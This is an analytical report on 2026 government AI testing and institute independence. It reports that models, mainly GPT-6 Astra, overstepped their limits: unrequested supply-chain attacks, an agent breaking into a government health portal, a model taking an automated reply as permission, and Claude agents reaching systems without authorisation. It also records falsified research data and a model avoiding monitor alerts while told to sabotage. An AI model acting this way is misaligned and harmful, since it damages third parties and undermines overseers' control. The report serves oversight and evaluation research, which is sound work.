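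Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's system card gives a different AISI figure for Astra's out-of-scope behaviour, 12 percent (60 of 499 runs). The two figures evidently come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting, so the gap does not show that the model changed.

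The 12 percent rate applies to instructions that did not mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra overstepped in only two of 500 runs. Clearer instructions therefore cut the rate about 30-fold, which is helpful to anyone using such an agent, but the two runs show that Astra does not always obey a clear limit.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written it. A tester who counted only requests for permission would have rated Astra the most careful of the three models.

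OpenAI claimed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the company's own tests supported this. In one test, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In another, the models ran into warnings or blocked access during their tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, using simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking.

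In AISI's simulations, however, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. AISI's result refutes OpenAI's claim if the claim covers every situation, but not if it describes an average over ordinary work. The contrast also suggests that Astra's restraint around OpenAI's planted target did not carry over very well to AISI's simulations. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that its result of zero does not show that Astra would stay within every limit.

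The card included the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) figures for Astra but no comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published that comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the card.

### What these results imply about the product

In both tests, OpenAI's models ran without their cyber classifiers, so the results show how the models tend to behave when those filters aren't blocking them. These results apply most directly to settings where people use unfiltered models, such as a developer's own research or a government test.

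To learn how the product behaves, AISI would have to run the same scenarios with every safeguard on. AISI acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but OpenAI's card does not give the share they stop. If they stopped nine out of ten, the 60 cases in 499 would fall to about six, or 1.2 percent. If they stopped half, 30 would remain. For customers, OpenAI has added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The company admits that the monitor may miss misbehaviour, that harm can occur before it steps in, and that it cannot automatically pause some requests made through the API.

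The same limit applies to AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result is not evidence for or against OpenAI's statement, reported by TRT Haber, that customers need extra vetting for wider access to the model.

The results depend on the test setting as much as on the filters. AISI combined a hard task, a history of failure and apparently open internet access because that combination had caused problems before. Few customers will create these conditions, so the 12 percent figure from these runs does not apply to customers' sessions. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and they can mistake real systems for simulated ones.

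Good results from such tests are weaker evidence than bad ones. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research, but noted that its tests covered only a small range of bad behaviour. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about the model, partly because it had so little time.

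AISI could design its September test because models had already attacked real software projects. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that a full assessment also requires spotting "novel failures that have not occurred in prior models", and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Developers can train a model to avoid a known failure, and a test built around that failure will then give a reassuring result.

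### Claims about the company itself

Some of the most important claims in a system card are about people and computers at the company. OpenAI says, for instance, that it did not create training exercises to prepare Astra for the test with the planted target. If it had, Astra's perfect record would be much weaker evidence of general restraint. A tester cannot easily tell from the finished model alone whether it practised for the test, and would need the training records to find out.

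Tests can sometimes confirm that a model learned something in training, but they can hardly ever confirm that it did not. In one OpenAI test, Astra received the details of a known software flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, which it had evidently learned about in training, and used that one to complete the attack.

OpenAI says that it monitors all internal work in which Astra models use tools, including training and tests, and that serious alerts page a person who can stop the work. Testing the model can help show whether the monitor notices bad behaviour. For example, when OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems in a simulation, the model sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert. But testing Astra can't show whether the monitor was running on every job.

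An auditor could use records to check whether the monitor covers every job that runs the model. The company would list all such jobs from a week the auditor chose, and the auditor would look for a random sample of them in the monitor's logs. If all 59 jobs in a sample appeared in the logs, the unmonitored share would probably be below 5 percent, by the same arithmetic as for failed attacks. The check would miss any job left off the company's list, so the auditor would also want an independent source, such as records of which chips were busy.

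No test of a model can show whether its weights are secure, because theft does not change how the model works and a stolen copy works identically. An outside team could try to break into the company's storage, but as with jailbreaks, a successful attempt would reveal a weakness while a failed one would not prove that there are none. Investigators would need access logs to find out whether someone had already copied the weights. OpenAI says that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has systems for detecting theft, but an outsider cannot confirm either claim from the model's answers.

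### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and reported it to Australia in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then confirmed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security.

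If AISI had tested the same model in July, with the safeguards off and its full reasoning visible, the testers might have found that it could and would break into a government website. That would have been a valuable warning, but the tests could not have shown that the model had already done so. OpenAI could not have told the testers either, because it did not yet know. The evidence would have been in logs of the agent's activity or of the portal's traffic, which someone would have had to search.

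From August, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the break-in, so an institute with a right to ask about recent incidents could have learned of it before Australia did. Internal messages and incident records would show who knew and when, and why the company took until September to report it. OpenAI may have needed the time to work out which files the agent had opened, or it may have been slow, and neither the dates alone nor tests on the model can show which.

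Other organisations have also had to search their records. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's agents were active on the live internet from 25 July, but staff did not discover this until 28 July, when security monitoring detected unusual traffic. The institute is checking earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed and plans an independent review with METR. If it needs its logs to be sure of what happened in its own tests, it can't expect to learn what happened inside a company by testing a model.

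Records also have gaps, because a company decides what to log and how long to keep it, and it may have promised some customers not to retain their data. OpenAI notes that, because of such promises, it cannot always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation. Interviews with staff can fill some of these gaps if the staff know the answer and feel free to give it.

### Three sentences from one system card

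OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cites outside tests by AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary published the same day, repeats the card's claims about jailbreaks and authorised scope but doesn't mention AISI's findings. The table takes one sentence from the card about safeguards, one about behaviour and one about company conduct, and shows what an outsider would need to check each.

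| OpenAI's claim | Access needed | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Both products with their release safeguards on, the same testers and hours for each, and no account bans | These testers found Astra harder to bypass on the subjects they tried | Whether a better or more patient attacker would get through, and whether later changes weakened the safeguards |
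| Astra is "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" | Both models without classifiers, then both products with safeguards on, and preferably the full reasoning | Astra overstepped less often in the situations tested, as it did in OpenAI's tests but not in AISI's supply-chain test | Situations that nobody tested, and how often the tested ones arise in real use |
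| "Workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused" | Job records, monitoring logs and interviews with the staff responsible; access to the model does not help | OpenAI paused the non-compliant jobs found in the records until they met its rules | Jobs missing from the records, and whether the safeguards worked on jobs that continued |

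## Whether dependence affects what institutes publish

Tests refute companies' claims more easily than they confirm them, so an institute that tests well will often have bad news about a model. The developer that receives the bad news also decides whether the institute sees its next model. This suggests a simple argument that voluntary access makes testers quieter:

1. An institute needs early access to models to do its work.
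2. The developer can withdraw that access.
3. Unwelcome findings make the developer more likely to withdraw it.
4. The institute will therefore soften such findings, delay them or keep them to itself.

Nobody has to threaten anyone for this to happen, because testers can work out the risk for themselves.

There is little doubt that institutes need access and that developers can withdraw it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe early access as the centre of AISI's operating model, and AISI has no legal power to compel it. Ministers have cited that access in Parliament as proof of the institute's standing, so losing it would embarrass them too.

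The argument's weak point is its claim that unwelcome findings make withdrawal more likely. Suppose an institute expects to test ten more models from one developer, and there is a 10 percent chance that the developer will cut it off before the first of them even if it publishes nothing critical. If a critical report raises that chance to 15 percent, the institute loses 0.05 × 10, or half a model's worth of testing, on average. Most testers would accept that. If the report raises the chance to 60 percent, the institute loses five models' worth, and a tester might hesitate. The pressure to stay quiet or soften a report therefore depends on how much the report raises the chance of withdrawal, not on how likely the developer is to withdraw access for other reasons.

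Testers don't know these percentages and have to act on what they believe. If AISI's staff believed that a developer had denied them access to a model because of a critical report, they might write the next one more gently, even if that belief was wrong.

### Mythos 5 in August and Mythos 5.1 in September

One sequence of events seems to fit the argument well. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a hacking test. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first.

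The order of events doesn't show that the report caused the decision. Anthropic's stated reason was that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. If that is true, AISI would have gone without Mythos 5.1 even if it had praised Mythos 5. AISI's lack of access is therefore little evidence of retaliation, since it seems to have been about as likely without the critical report.

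The report could still have mattered in a smaller way if it irritated Anthropic and made it less keen to ask Washington for an exception for AISI. Nothing public suggests that this happened. It would help to know when Anthropic decided to keep the model in the United States, since a decision made before AISI's report could not have been a response to it. It would also help to know whether AISI got Mythos 5.1 later than other foreign partners.

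ITPro described the events of late September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. "Declined" implies that Anthropic made the choice, but the reported White House request that month also went to OpenAI. Counting it as a second refusal by Anthropic overstates the case for retaliation.

OpenAI's behaviour is better evidence, because AISI has reported problems with its models several times. AISI found ways round the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and then of GPT-5.6, and each time OpenAI let it test the next model. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November.

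Some of those findings were probably welcome, because a developer that learns of a jailbreak before launch can fix it. The September finding was harder to welcome, because OpenAI had said that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept sharing models after that report too, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that unwelcome findings lead to withdrawal. But this evidence covers only one company, and Anthropic might behave differently.

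### Ways in which a finding could disappear

An institute can bury a finding without writing anything false. It can leave out the model's name, report an average without the worst result, or publish after customers have lost interest. Outsiders usually can't detect this, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Dependence would most easily affect what institutes publish through the terms for reviewing draft reports, which are also the terms least is known about. No published agreement states whether a developer may read a draft, ask for changes or block publication. Some review is reasonable, because company engineers can correct a wrong version number and may spot a passage that would teach readers how to repeat an attack. But a right to check a draft for errors can turn into negotiation over its wording, particularly when the institute hopes to receive another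 model from the same developer a few weeks later.

Many findings reach the public only through the developer's system card, and the developer decides what to include. OpenAI's card for Astra left out AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone who read only the card would not have known that AISI's results pointed the opposite way from OpenAI's.

Companies do publish unfavourable results, though. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but neither lists any from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have left them out. Only CAISI could explain which, and it had stopped publishing by then.

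A company benefits from being able to say that a government tested its model, even if it never mentions the result. Google DeepMind, for example, cited AISI's testing when British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. This gives companies a reason to prefer testers that say little in public. It also gives the institute some bargaining power, because a company that drops AISI loses the right to use its name, and an institute's name would soon be of no use to companies if it never criticised anyone.

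Developers also need government testers for other reasons, including the testers' classified knowledge and, in the United States, the administration's goodwill. OpenAI was among the companies that talked to administration officials in mid-2026 about preserving CAISI's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story syndicated in Hindustan Times. The companies may have acted out of self-interest, because if CAISI lost its role, their models would go to national security officials, who might be more willing to slow a release.

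### What AISI published in 2026

AISI's 2026 reports suggest that dependence on developers has not silenced it. In its report on the July test, AISI named Mythos 5 as the main offender and described in detail how one agent deceived a volunteer. AISI had a second reason to withhold the report, which also disclosed its own failure to monitor the test.

The September report on Astra came at an even more awkward time. Four days earlier, Politico had revealed the White House's request to hold new models back. AISI therefore had reason to fear losing access to OpenAI's next model when it published its least flattering comparison of two of the company's models.

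There is also no sign that AISI delayed the comparison much. It published the comparison 25 days after Astra's system card, which is within the range of earlier reports. In 2024 the British and American institutes published their joint findings 28 days after the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a long delay for unfavorable findings would have been noticeable.

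Less is known about how AISI has treated Anthropic since it lost access to Mythos 5.1. The September and December reports were both about OpenAI models, so they wouldn't show whether AISI had become more cautious about Anthropic.

British officials have been much less candid about their access to models than about the models themselves. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Neither Burnham nor the spokesperson explained why the model was missing or complained about it. Ministers had earlier refused to say which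 companies shared their models.

That looks more like the silence the argument predicts, though dependence on developers isn't the only possible cause. Ministers also wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, and some of the information was commercially sensitive. Still, AISI has published damaging facts about a model's behaviour within weeks, while the public has had to wait for leaks and parliamentary questions to learn whether a company cooperated.

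### The halt in CAISI's publications

By 9 June 2026, government officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Hindustan Times. CAISI stopped publishing that month but continued to test models and coordinate with other agencies.

White House officials had already instructed CAISI to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website containing the announcement in May without explanation.

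The only reason reported for the halt was that the administration was implementing Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work, but she gave no reason for the halt. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing. These officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

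A pause to implement the order would have made some sense in June, since officials had not yet decided which findings to classify. But they finished the order's testing framework around 1 August, and on 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing. Either implementation took much longer than the framework or the temporary pause had become a lasting policy.

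The halt may have had exceptions, since CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, is public knowledge. An exception for Chinese models would suit an administration that wants to show American models are ahead, but no official seems to have announced one.

Members of Congress objected within weeks. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that published research helps American companies build better models and tests. He also praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and for exposing their security flaws (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His arguments concerned competition with China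 rather than public accountability, and may have been the ones most likely to persuade this White House.

ABC News dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, so it must either mean later enquiries or have overlooked Budd's letter. No official answer to the letter or to the August questions seems to be public. The Commerce Department has been slow to answer other members too. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that it had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She gave it until 6 November to reply. Her complaint was about the whole department, not CAISI in particular.

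The department also weakened a rule that might have helped CAISI's staff resist interference. On 19 August it issued a new scientific integrity policy that dropped earlier commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The policy covers Commerce's agencies, and a similar letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists NIST, CAISI's parent, among the bodies whose data the public relies on. Both letters were mostly about economic and census statistics. CAISI had stopped publishing two months earlier, so the new policy can't explain the halt, but it removed a written standard that staff could have cited to oppose another halt.

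Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The arrangement is hard for outsiders to follow because CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department, while political staff may see its findings first. Critics who fear muted findings and supporters who hope for more money could both be right, since a well-funded office with access to the president can still say nothing publicly.

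As an immediate result, outsiders now learn what American government testers found mainly from companies. Three weeks into the halt, Anthropic reported that CAISI had praised Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI could not publish its own account, so readers can't tell whether it had reservations that Anthropic left out.

In this case the developers did not cause the silence, and at least one of them lobbied for the testers. A law that forced companies to hand over their models would have made no difference, because CAISI already had models to test. Such a law might even make matters worse if it gave access to a more secretive agency. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give it to the National Security Agency. The review process under the executive order already keeps many details confidential, as Tucker reported in August in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape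 behind closed doors* (2026).

Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but an administration could still keep it from publishing its findings. To prevent that, Congress would need to require publication by a fixed date and let CAISI withhold only specified kinds of information.

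### The letter to Andy Burnham

Institutes also report their findings privately. CAISI kept advising other agencies after its public reports stopped, and AISI briefs ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre on findings that the public may never see. A government can act on private advice, and testers can include exploits and company secrets that they could not publish. But outsiders can't check the advice or find out whether ministers ignored it.

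AISI's directors sent Burnham a letter on 29 November 2026. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the letter had briefed him on the growing risks, and he asked AISI to publish it. Both published it the next day, when Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee. The letter was four pages long and was released a day after its date, so it may well have been written with the public in mind. Burnham had also been talking to AISI in the preceding days, and those conversations remain private.

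AISI was blunt about risk, writing that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds that AISI thought signs of self-improvement might become available only after it had begun.

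On access, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn late what the models can do, according to Inc. Russia's summary. AISI also told Burnham that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. This was serious criticism of the companies AISI depends on, made to a prime minister and then to the public. As reported in the press, however, it was aimed at the whole industry and did not mention Mythos 5.1 or any company that had refused access.

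The letter also shows that an institute can depend on developers for information, whether or not it fears losing access. AISI used companies' own figures to show how quickly they were automating AI research. Anthropic had reported that Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI had reported that its average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that much of its data came from developers' internal assessments. Any institute has to rely on such figures until it can see the records behind them.

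AISI planned to follow the letter with draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk. It had taken the same approach in October, when it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". An institute afraid of losing access to models would probably write that, but so would one that left lawmaking to ministers. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, went further, telling IT Pro in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain shouldn't need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

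### What a published result should state

Outsiders can't read the drafts that an institute discarded, but they can judge a published result much better if it includes a few facts:

- **Version.** The exact checkpoint tested, and whether it was the one released. If the developer changed it afterwards, the institute should say whether it repeated any tests.
- **Dates.** When the institute received the model, when testing began and ended, when the developer got the findings, when it decided to release the model, and when customers could use it.
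- **Access.** What the testers could see, use or alter, and anything they asked for and did not get.
- **Safeguards.** Which ones were on, off or reduced, including the model's trained refusals as well as separate filters.
- **Runs.** The number of attempts, successes and failures, the computing budget for each attempt, and any runs that the testers excluded, with the reason.
- **Review.** Who read the text before publication, what they asked the institute to change, what it changed, and whether any of them could have blocked it.

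AISI's December result for GPT-6.2 Astra meets much of this standard, since the test dates, the state of the cyber safeguards, the number of runs and AISI's mistake with the router are public. But nobody seems to have said publicly whether OpenAI or the White House read the report before publication, or whether either asked for changes.

The entry on review can be short. An institute could write, for example, that the developer saw the draft on 20 November, corrected two facts and asked for three deletions, and that the institute accepted one because the passage would have helped attackers. Developers would probably make fewer requests if they knew the institute would publish them.

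Outsiders can't use the list to find out about results that an institute never publishes. They would need a register of completed tests, with each model added once it is on sale. If an institute had tested 30 models and published results for 18, readers would at least know to ask about the other 12. The institute could also announce a publication date before it starts testing, when neither it nor the developer knows whether the results will be good. Outsiders would then notice any delay, and the institute would have to explain it.

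AISI could probably adopt most of this on its own, although developers might object to the register. CAISI could publish a list of the released models it has tested without revealing classified findings, but for now it would presumably need the White House's permission.
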